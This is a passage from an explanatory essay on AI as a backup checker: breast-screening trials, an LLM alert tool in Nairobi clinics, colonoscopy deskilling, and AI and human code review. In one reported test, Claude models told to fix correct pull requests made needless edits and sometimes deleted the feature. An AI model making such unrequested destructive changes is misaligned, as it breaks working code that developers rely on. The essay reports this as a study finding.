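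Results from the control group are suggestive. The software also scored that group's scans, but the radiologists read them in ordinary viewers. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 scans that the software classified as normal, or 23 per 100,000. The rate in the AI group was 13 per 100,000. At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers among the scans tagged as normal instead of 20.

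One would expect that gap if the tag made radiologists less careful, but the evidence is weak. There were so few cancers that chance could plausibly explain it. Radiologists in the AI group also sent about the same share of tagged scans to a consensus conference as the control group did, roughly 5 percent, so they weren't simply accepting the tag. And the tagged scans in the two groups may have differed, because radiologists could see the tag in their worklist before they chose a viewer. Even if the tag did make radiologists miss 16 cancers, the alert led them to find far more.

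Radiologists spent less time on scans the AI had tagged as normal. The median reading time was 16 seconds for these scans, 30 seconds for scans with neither a tag nor an alert, and 99 seconds for those the AI classified as highly suspicious. Average times were longer, at 39 seconds for tagged scans and 67 for all others. Eisemann and colleagues could not measure reading times in the control group, so the difference may partly reflect that a plainly healthy breast is quicker to read.

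Spending less time on the tagged scans is not necessarily a sign of complacency. Radiologists found only one cancer for about every 7,700 of them. If each of the two readings took the average 39 seconds, they spent nearly 170 hours per cancer. They also recalled 95 women for each cancer they found this way, compared with about 7 for the AI group as a whole. Reviewing the alerts took much less time for each cancer found, under an hour even if each alert had taken five minutes.

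Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, reading work would have fallen by 57 percent and recalls by 15 percent compared with the control group. Detection would have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6 percent higher when people read everything. On these figures, the human backup added little, and the case for keeping it depends on how often the AI's errors would matter and whether the software keeps working as well as it did in the study.

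The overall gain, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, needs some caution because it depends on a statistical correction. The raw rates were 6.0 and 6.4. Some radiologists had used the AI viewer to read the scans tagged as normal and then switched to their ordinary software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group. When they applied the method to a placebo intervention, it showed almost no effect, as it should.

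More than half of the gain in detection came from ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Some women may therefore have had treatment they didn't need, and PRAIM cannot yet show how many others benefited from an earlier diagnosis.

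### When AI decides how many people look

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to ordinary reading by two radiologists, which avoided the problem of radiologists choosing their own software. Its first analysis covered 80,033 women. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

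Later results are stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29 percent, with 44 percent less reading work. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which makes overdiagnosis a less likely explanation than in PRAIM. The trial also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next and are the closest measure of what the radiologists and the AI missed together. The AI group had 12 percent fewer of these. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse.

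MASAI is therefore good evidence that a screening programme can use far fewer human readings without missing more cancers. It is harder to use as evidence for either arrangement, because the AI did several things at once. It gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists decide, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes.

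For low-scoring scans, the AI in effect made the first judgment, and one radiologist remained to catch its errors. Two people judged each high-scoring scan with the help of the AI's marks. Cutting the workload by 44 percent from two readings per scan leaves 1.12 readings per scan, so roughly 12 percent of scans must have had a second reader.

The AI also changed how often radiologists could expect to find a cancer. In Norwegian data, the version of the software used in MASAI gave 87 percent of the cancers detected by screening a score of 10. If the same was true in Sweden, about one in 20 high-scoring scans contained a cancer that the radiologists found, compared with about one in 1,000 of the others. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so radiologists who knew a scan's score may have done better on the high-scoring scans for that reason alone. The 29 percent gain could come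 from this effect, from the marks, or from the choice of which scans got a second reader. Separating these explanations would take a trial with more than two groups.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read every scan without seeing the AI's output. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the scan went to a consensus conference even when both radiologists had passed it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than two radiologists alone. The AI's output could not affect where the radiologists looked or reassure them about a particular scan, though they might still have relaxed because they knew the AI would check their work. ScreenTrustCAD also tested the AI with only one radiologist, and Eisemann and colleagues cite a 4 percent gain in detection and a 4 percent fall in recalls for that pairing.

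In a British evaluation of Google's mammography system, the AI was more likely to miss a cancer if people had missed it too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests on 115,973 past mammograms, with 39 months of follow-up to reveal cancers that nobody had noticed at the time. The first radiologist had caught 44 percent of all the cancers, and the AI caught 54 percent. But the AI caught only 25 percent of the interval cancers, which the screening programme had missed. Some of these may have been nearly invisible when the X-ray was taken.

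Multiplying the two overall miss rates would therefore overstate what the pair could do. The pair would still do better than people alone. In a simulation, replacing the second radiologist with the AI raised detection by 17.7 percent and cut reading time by 32 percent. The radiologists in the simulation did not know about the AI, so the figures leave out any change in how carefully they would read if they knew.

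### A language model that checks clinicians' notes

The mammography systems look at the same image as the doctor. A tool in Nairobi has to work from what the clinician has typed. Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics there, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to OpenAI's GPT-4o model each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model returns one of three colours:

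- **Green** means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- **Yellow** means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician acts first and can overrule every alert, so the automation is the backup. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. For the others, it ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. A panel of 108 physicians who did not know about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits.

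| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult |
|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% |

Error rates were high to begin with. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits, which implies that the panel found treatment errors in roughly 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. But the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, and their agreement was only "fair" on the standard scale. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

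Penda put much of its effort into deciding when and how often the tool should interrupt clinicians. An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 percent of visits. When Penda made the checks automatic, it first ran them as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take the plan back. Penda therefore changed the checks to run when the clinician leaves a field.

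Penda set the alert thresholds mostly by putting examples of red, yellow and green cases in the model's instructions. It made missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, a reason for a red alert. It relaxed the rules on incomplete medical histories, which had been setting off too many alerts, and stopped the model from asking for tests that the clinics could not perform. For a while, a fault meant that acknowledging a red alert counted as leaving a field, which set off another check and sometimes another red alert. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming.

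None of this was enough to make clinicians act on the alerts. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to coach the others and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 13 percent in this later period, up from 4 percent in the first month, which could have been due to chance.

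The study also has some evidence on whether clinicians became careless. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which the first attempt set off a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent, while it stayed at 45 to 50 percent among the others. If clinicians had left the checking to the software, one would expect the share to rise. The fall resembles the behavior of the Michigan drivers who learned to avoid whatever triggered a warning.

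However, the measure came from the same model that the clinicians had learned from. They may have learned to write notes that the model rated well, and their notes did become longer. The measure also leaves out errors that the model missed, and the physicians found treatment errors in 34 percent of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment. To find out whether clinicians with the tool became less careful about such errors, researchers would have to compare the two groups on problems the model had missed, as the laboratory studies of prescribing alerts did.

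The tool and the clinician can also fail together. If the clinician forgets to ask about a symptom, it never enters the record, and the tool cannot take it into account. Penda's staff reported 12 safety incidents during the study. In 3 of them, the tool could not have helped because the necessary details were missing or the patient had left early.

Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. The extra time was concentrated in visits where the model ran many checks, so Korom and colleagues think clinicians spent it dealing with the alerts.

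### Fewer errors, but no clear change for patients

Eight days after a visit, 3.8 percent of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients never answered the follow-up call. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested patient outcomes directly in a randomised trial. They assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda to work with or without a nearly identical version of the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients.

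The researchers counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an emergency referral or a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know which group each patient had been in decided which cases counted. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, in the tool's favour, with an uncertainty range of 0.55 to 1.08. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause 1.

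The trial had too few patients to detect the benefit that the earlier study suggests. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 20 to 10 per 1,000. If failures fell by the same 13 percent as treatment errors, they would drop only to about 17 per 1,000. Simulations after the trial indicated that detecting modest changes in rare outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so even many errors may lead to few failures.

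Another possible reason is that clinicians did not follow good advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 92 percent definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28 percent of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its results may be closer to what an ordinary clinic would get.

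The panel did find that notes were better with the tool, including more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The physicians in the earlier study also worked from notes, so some of the error reduction they found may have been better record-keeping, though the trial cannot show how much.

Clinicians sometimes accepted bad advice too. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the earlier version with the button. The reviewers judged the model's advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67 of these visits (58 percent). They acted on only 22 percent of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their original notes.

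Clinicians appeared to trust the model when it was wrong and ignore it when it was right, partly because much of the most serious harmful advice endorsed a test or treatment they had already chosen. They could follow that advice without changing anything, whereas following helpful advice meant admitting an error and revising the plan. A second checker that agrees with a mistake does less damage than one that introduces a new mistake, though it may make the clinician more confident.

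Penda's own quality team had audited 100 cases from that version and found no unsafe advice. At the 8 percent rate that the later reviewers found, 100 cases would almost certainly have included several examples. The two groups must have applied different standards, so a reported rate of harmful advice means little without the definition used.

### Detection when the software is off

Colonoscopy studies have also examined how doctors who use detection software perform without it. In a colonoscopy, the doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. As the doctor looks, the software draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp, and the doctor decides what to do about it.

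Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at several Polish centres before and after they began to use such software. Detection in colonoscopies performed without the software fell significantly once the doctors were using it in others. If the software caused the fall, working with an automated checker made the doctors worse at their own part of the task, which is direct evidence against the claim that automation as backup does not reduce human vigilance.

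In the laboratory studies of mammogram prompts and prescribing alerts, people relied on a checker while it was running. The Polish doctors had no checker during the examinations in question, so the loss would have to come from a habit or a decline in skill that they carried over. The same may have happened to the first officers who became inactive after flying the L-1011.

One possible explanation is that the software changes how doctors search. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for a box to appear may keep looking at the middle of the picture after the software is turned off. If this is the reason, the problem may be specific to software that prompts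 people during the search. PRAIM's alert appeared only after the radiologist had finished looking, so radiologists had less opportunity to form that habit.

The Polish study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who worked without the software throughout. Anything else that changed between the periods could explain the fall in detection, including the doctors' workload and the kinds of patient they saw. In Pedersen and colleagues' data, doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 56 percent of people under surveillance for earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16 percent of people with inflammatory bowel disease. If 10 in every 100 patients had come from the second group instead of the first, detection would have fallen by 4 percentage points with no change in the doctors' skill.

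Pedersen and colleagues tested for a loss of skill in Norway with a different design. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers had taken it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
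| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. Their rate afterwards did not differ reliably from their rate at the start, after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination. The experienced doctors showed no reliable change in any phase. This fits the proofreading experiment, in which skilled writers had the least to gain from a checker.

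The Norwegian result is compatible with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using the software in some examinations when the researchers measured their work in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the software is gone. That would not help a hospital that uses the software for most patients and has to manage without it for the rest.

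The Norwegian study was also too small to rule out a considerable loss. For the experienced doctors, the figures are consistent with a fall from 28 percent to about 23 percent, as well as with a small improvement. Three of the six got worse and three got better. Among the less experienced doctors, three performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, and nearly a year and a half passed on average between their first-phase and last-phase examinations, so one might expect them to have improved. Such improvement could have offset some loss and left their rate unchanged, although the researchers found no reliable effect of time by itself.

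Two other studies are more encouraging. Pedersen and colleagues describe one by Okumura and colleagues, who followed doctors for three years after their hospital introduced the software and found that their performance in examinations without it did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding polyps improved faster than before, but weaker ones did not. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared the later independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with the software than among those who had trained without it. With so few doctors, differences in talent could explain the result.

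A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning experienced doctors to work with or without the software, then measuring both groups on unassisted examinations at the same time. It could also switch the software off permanently for some doctors to see whether any loss fades. Hospitals would have to accept that some patients are examined without the software, which becomes harder to justify if the software is known to help.

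## AI reviewing code written by people

An AI code reviewer checks finished work, like the alert in the German screening study, which appeared only after a radiologist had judged the scan. But a software change usually has both an author and a colleague who reviews it, and the AI could make either less careful. The author may rely on it to find mistakes, and the colleague may read only the lines it flags.

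### What happens in a review

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sells a reviewer for pull requests. Anthropic's *Set up Code Review for Claude Code* describes these steps:

1. A review starts when the author opens a pull request, whenever the author adds to it, or when someone asks for one in a comment.
2. Several agents read the changed lines and the surrounding code, each looking for a different class of problem.
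3. A verification step compares the suspected problems with how the code behaves and drops the false ones.
4. The tool removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the lines concerned. If it has found nothing, it posts a short comment to confirm that.
5. The author and the human reviewers decide what to do. The tool neither approves nor blocks the change.

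By default, the tool looks for bugs that would break the software in use and does not flag formatting or missing tests. A team can add its own rules in a file, such as requiring a test for every new interface. A review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average.

It makes sense to let the tool only comment, because a wrong edit can break code that worked, while a wrong comment wastes only a few minutes of someone's time. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) describes a test in which three Claude models were told to review and fix five correct pull requests. They left the code alone in only 9 of 75 runs, and in 5 runs they deleted the feature. When a separate automated checker first reported that there was nothing to fix, the models left the code alone every time. Five pull requests are a small sample, and the instruction to fix something invites edits.

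The confirmation in step 4 may also affect people. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human inspection, but concedes that an unsure human reviewer usually says so, while a language model may approve the change without showing doubt.

### How many known bugs agents find

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft. They took 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects. In half of the changes, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before merging. In the other half, the bug got through review and someone fixed it later. They also collected 800 changes from two very large private code bases at one company.

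Each agent received the change, its title and description, and the project as it stood at the time, but was not told that there was a bug. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether any of the agent's findings matched the known bug. Their verdicts agreed closely with human verdicts on a sample of 40 reviews.

The table shows results for four of the ten models on the open-source changes. The first two columns count a bug as found if it was among the agent's top five findings:

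| Model | Bugs that reviewers caught before merging | Bugs found after merging | All bugs, top finding only | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 36% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66% | 49% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70% | 47% | 39% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 64% | 42% | 6.3 |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9 percent of all the bugs, compared with 47.7 percent for Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier. Part of that gain comes from Opus 5 posting nearly three times as many findings. If a developer reads only the top finding, the improvement is 6 percentage points instead of 24.

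Opus 5 missed 20 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 36 percent of the bugs they had missed, so the human and AI misses are correlated, at about 0.17. A human reviewer and Opus 5 together would miss 18 percent of these bugs, compared with 14 percent if their misses were independent.

Yang and colleagues say that human reviewers and the agent together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs, while human reviewers alone catch 50 percent. The 50 percent follows from how they built the benchmark, although while collecting bugs they did find about equal numbers that reviewers had caught and missed. They got the 82.1 percent by adding the agent's catches to what human reviewers caught in the past without an agent, which assumes that the reviewers would have read just as carefully with one. None of these figures can include bugs that nobody has found yet.

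### Changes on which agents fail

Agents did worse on large changes and on those that mixed source code with tests or configuration files. After adjusting for size and other differences, their odds of detecting a new bug in a bug fix were about half their odds of detecting one in a change that added a feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook new bugs that it introduces.

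The odds that agents detected a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. Agents found severe bugs more often than minor ones and did poorly on bugs that made the software hard to use.

Detection was up to 25.5 percent lower on the private code bases than on the open-source projects. In the private code, 23 percent of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects, but this difference accounted for only a fifth of the gap. The models may also have seen some of the open-source fixes in training, whereas they could not have seen the private ones. A company will probably get a lower detection rate on its own software than the headline rate.

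Six leading models opened the faulty file in 96 percent of runs but identified the bug in only 56 percent, so most failures came after they had found the right file. The models mostly read and searched, and ran code in about 8 percent of their steps. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the author's description both gave its intended behavior. A colleague who trusted the description could easily make the same mistake.

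### Counting false findings

The benchmark does not measure how many findings are false. Opus 5 posts about six findings per review, and usually at least five of them concern something other than the known bug. These others may be real bugs, trivial issues or mistakes.

Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, did measure this, using somewhat older models on 174 changes with known bugs. Another model sorted the comments into three groups: those that identified the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise, meaning comments that were wrong, irrelevant or insignificant. They compared agents that reviewed a change once with agents that then went back to search for anything they had missed:

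| | Known bugs found | Share of comments that were noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one pass | 27% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2, repeated search | 33% | 34% |
| GPT-5-mini, one pass | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini, repeated search | 28% | 52% |

For GPT-5.2, these rates imply that the repeated search found 10 more bugs and added about 160 noisy comments, or about 16 for each extra bug. That might be worthwhile for software that controls payments, but hardly for an internal dashboard.

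What counts as a false finding also depends on the question. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 27 cases in which Claude 5.5 models rejected a correct patch. In 24, the model had pointed to a real defect, and usually the official fix had the same defect. In five cases the defect lay outside the problem the patch was meant to solve, though the researchers often disagreed about which cases belonged in that group. Only one rejection was definitely based on a defect that didn't occur. Someone who wants to finish a small fix may regard all 27 as noise, while the owner of the code base may be glad to know about most of them.

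### How AI comments affect a human reviewer

Yang and colleagues cite an experiment on the effects of starting a code review from AI comments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals, and analysed 72 of their reviews. The researchers had planted 48 problems, from misleading documentation to errors in logic, in short programs of 75 to 528 lines.

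The developers worked under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, they reviewed the program unaided. In the second, they started from a review generated by GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they received a review that identified every planted problem. The researchers told them that an AI had written this review, but had written it themselves and used ChatGPT only to rephrase it.

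| | Unaided | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review, average | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Developers kept 89 percent of GPT-4's points on average, so their reviews reported more problems, but no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted problems an average of 2.2 and the additional ones GPT-4 had raised an average of 1.6. GPT-4 missed some serious errors, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

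GPT-4's reviews already contained 42 percent of the planted problems on average, so the developers added very little. If they had found half of the problems independently of GPT-4, the total would have been about 71 percent. Like Skitka's students, they lost most of the advantage of a second checker by relying on it. Their comments also clustered on the lines GPT-4 had flagged, while unaided reviewers commented on a wider range of code.

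Reviewing didn't get faster either, even for developers who had the complete review, because they still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The 14 extra minutes could be due to chance, and Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may have been too small to detect real differences.

AI reviewers have changed a lot since then. GPT-4 received a program and a one-sentence request for a detailed review. Current agents can search the whole project, and some tools verify their findings before posting them. The results with the complete review suggest that a better tool would improve detection, since developers who received that review kept its comments and so reported nearly everything. A reviewer who merely accepted Opus 5's findings might now catch more bugs than one working alone. But those improvements wouldn't make people search the lines that the tool leaves unmarked,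 and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current agent.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the human reviewer has finished, but developers may not like that order. At the Swedish company WirelessCar, researchers compared a tool that presented its review at the start with one that answered questions on request. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers generally preferred the AI to go first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Many of the developers Dorner and colleagues surveyed also expected AI to filter changes before a human read them.

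### What companies report

Anthropic uses its own reviewer on nearly every pull request. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), a company announcement that nobody outside has checked:

- The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent.
- The tool found something in 84 percent of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31 percent of changes of fewer than 50 lines.
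- Engineers marked less than 1 percent of its findings as incorrect.

The 54 percent presumably includes the tool's own comments, so it doesn't show that people comment more. Engineers can ignore a comment without marking it incorrect, so the share marked incorrect doesn't measure how many comments they reject. Anthropic gives an example of a bug caught before release but doesn't say how often this happens. In the example, a one-line change would have broken the login system of a live service, and its author said afterwards that they would not have noticed.

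The reported share of comments that developers acted on is considerably lower than 99 percent. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate of about 40 percent for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that flags violations of the company's written coding practices. Yang and colleagues mention an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers in that study acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close.

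Outside company reports, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6 percent of code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5 percent of those from human reviewers. The quality of the suggestions may explain much of the gap, but a program is also easier to ignore than a colleague. Adoption also doesn't prove that a suggestion was right. Code size and complexity increased more after developers adopted AI suggestions than after they adopted human ones.

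### Whether authors take less care

I found no study that measures whether people write worse code when they know an AI will review it. Tufano and colleagues studied only reviewers and left the effect on code authors to future work.

In interviews reported in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers said they felt answerable to their team when colleagues reviewed their code, but only to their own professional standards when a language model did. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) likewise warns that AI-assisted review may do less to build shared responsibility. An engineer may not mind showing a program a careless draft that they would be embarrassed to show a colleague. But engineers who feel less accountable to others don't necessarily make more mistakes.

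AI review may also help programmers write better code in the first place. At the clinics in Nairobi, clinicians with an AI checker wrote notes that set off fewer serious alerts on the first attempt. A programmer who gets the same comment three times may similarly stop making that error, at least in the forms the tool can detect.

The break-even condition gives a rough idea of how much carelessness would matter. Suppose that human reviewers stay as careful as before, that Opus 5 finds 64 percent of the bugs they miss, and that authors fix every bug it finds. More bugs would then reach users only if authors made more than 2.8 times as many as before. If authors acted on only 40 percent of its correct findings, that threshold would fall to about 1.35 times.

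To measure the effect, researchers could randomly assign pull requests to review by an AI, a colleague, or both, and tell each author which it will be before work begins. The main outcome would be the number of defects in the first version the author submits. These could be found by hidden tests and by independent experts who don't know which kind of review was assigned. It would help to count the defects the AI catches separately from those it misses, since authors may learn to avoid the first kind while becoming careless about the second.

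If 20 percent of first versions normally contained a defect, such a study would need about 1,100 changes per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 25 percent. It would need even more because each developer contributes several changes. It should also run for months, so that authors have time to learn how much the tool catches.

### Too many comments

Critics say that AI reviewers produce so much noise that developers will learn to ignore them, as pilots did with the altitude chime. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) lends this some support. For 12 of the 13 AI reviewers in its sample, less than 60 percent of the feedback was useful on average. This finding comes from 98 pull requests that coding agents had written and that projects had closed without merging, so the figure may not apply to ordinary changes by people.

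A team can reduce the noise by showing fewer comments. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, 89 percent of the correct findings were among the agent's top three. A tool that posted only its top three would lose about 11 percent of the known bugs it can find, but developers would have far less to read. Noise is also less harmful in code review than in a car, where a false alarm can make the automation brake or steer.

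Good ranking doesn't help when there is nothing to find. As with any alarm, a larger share of the tool's comments will be false when the author is careful, so careful authors may be the first to stop reading them. Anthropic's figures suggest that its tool makes no comments on most small changes, which should help. A team could also track how often developers act on correct comments. If that share falls while the tool's accuracy stays the same, developers have probably begun to ignore the comments.

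### The colleague who no longer reads the code

The other worry is that an AI reviewer will replace the human reviewer instead of supplementing them. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* quotes industry reports that 80 percent of pull requests get no human comments once AI review is turned on. By the benchmark's figures, Opus 5 alone would catch more of the known bugs than a human reviewer alone, but it would miss 28 percent of them, compared with 18 percent for the two together.

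Human reviewers do more than find bugs. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, list mentoring junior developers and spreading knowledge of how the software is built among the purposes of review. More than 95 percent of the AI comments in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* were about defects or improvements to the code, whereas human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change and passed on knowledge. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were relatively better at catching hard-to-maintain code, and agents at catching severe bugs.

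People seem to be giving each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source projects for AI research from early 2024 to June 2026. For pull requests with no sign of AI use, human comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of their earlier rate. AI reviewers may not be the cause, because regular contributors also submitted 183 percent more code. If the total number of human comments had stayed the same, that growth alone would have cut the rate to about 35 percent of its earlier level.

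Defenders of AI review can fairly reply that human colleagues often didn't read the code closely. Anthropic says it built its tool because reviewers skimmed many pull requests instead of reading them properly. Little is lost when AI replaces a reviewer who only skims, and requiring human approval won't make that reviewer read carefully.

Yang and colleagues would let AI review only narrow, low-consequence changes on its own and keep a person responsible for the rest. That would free people's time for large and mixed changes, where AI agents miss the most. For those changes, a team could hide the AI's comments until the human reviewer has posted theirs. The review would take as long as it does now, but the reviewer would have to read the code without knowing where the AI had found problems.

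## People reviewing code written by AI

A developer who reviews a coding agent's change may be the only person who reads it. The agent has usually run the project's tests already, so the change works at least on the cases those tests cover. The reviewer's main job is then to find silent defects, which are errors that pass the available checks and show only on closer inspection.

### An experiment with silent defects

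Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people catch such defects. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function from a written brief and put it straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reread the brief. The function had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it over. The researchers warned participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

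The researchers also decided in advance what the agent would produce. Its code was correct in two of the six tasks, had a silent defect but passed the checks in two, and failed the checks in the other two, where a comment explained what was wrong. The tasks came in two rounds, each with one task of each kind. Participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they began the second round.

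They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has a result, or 39 percent. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 tasks:

| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Participant examined a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
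| Participant produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

In all but six tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks. But in 23 tasks, like a pilot who reads the fuel gauge without doing the arithmetic, they ran the code or asked the agent to check it without any particular failure in mind.

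Reviewers also rarely suspected that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, and average confidence was almost as high as in the tasks where they fixed it. A team can't use reviewers' confidence to decide which approvals need a second look. Reviewers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and their average thoroughness rating was almost a full point higher for the task where they fixed the defect.

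Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of reading would have exposed the other defects. Participants also spent longer on the task with the lowest success rate than on the one with the highest.

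### One wrong symbol

In the task with the lowest success rate, the agent had to merge overlapping class times in the same room. Its code checked whether the next class started before or exactly when the current one ended (`<=`), but the brief required it to check only whether the class started before then (`<`).

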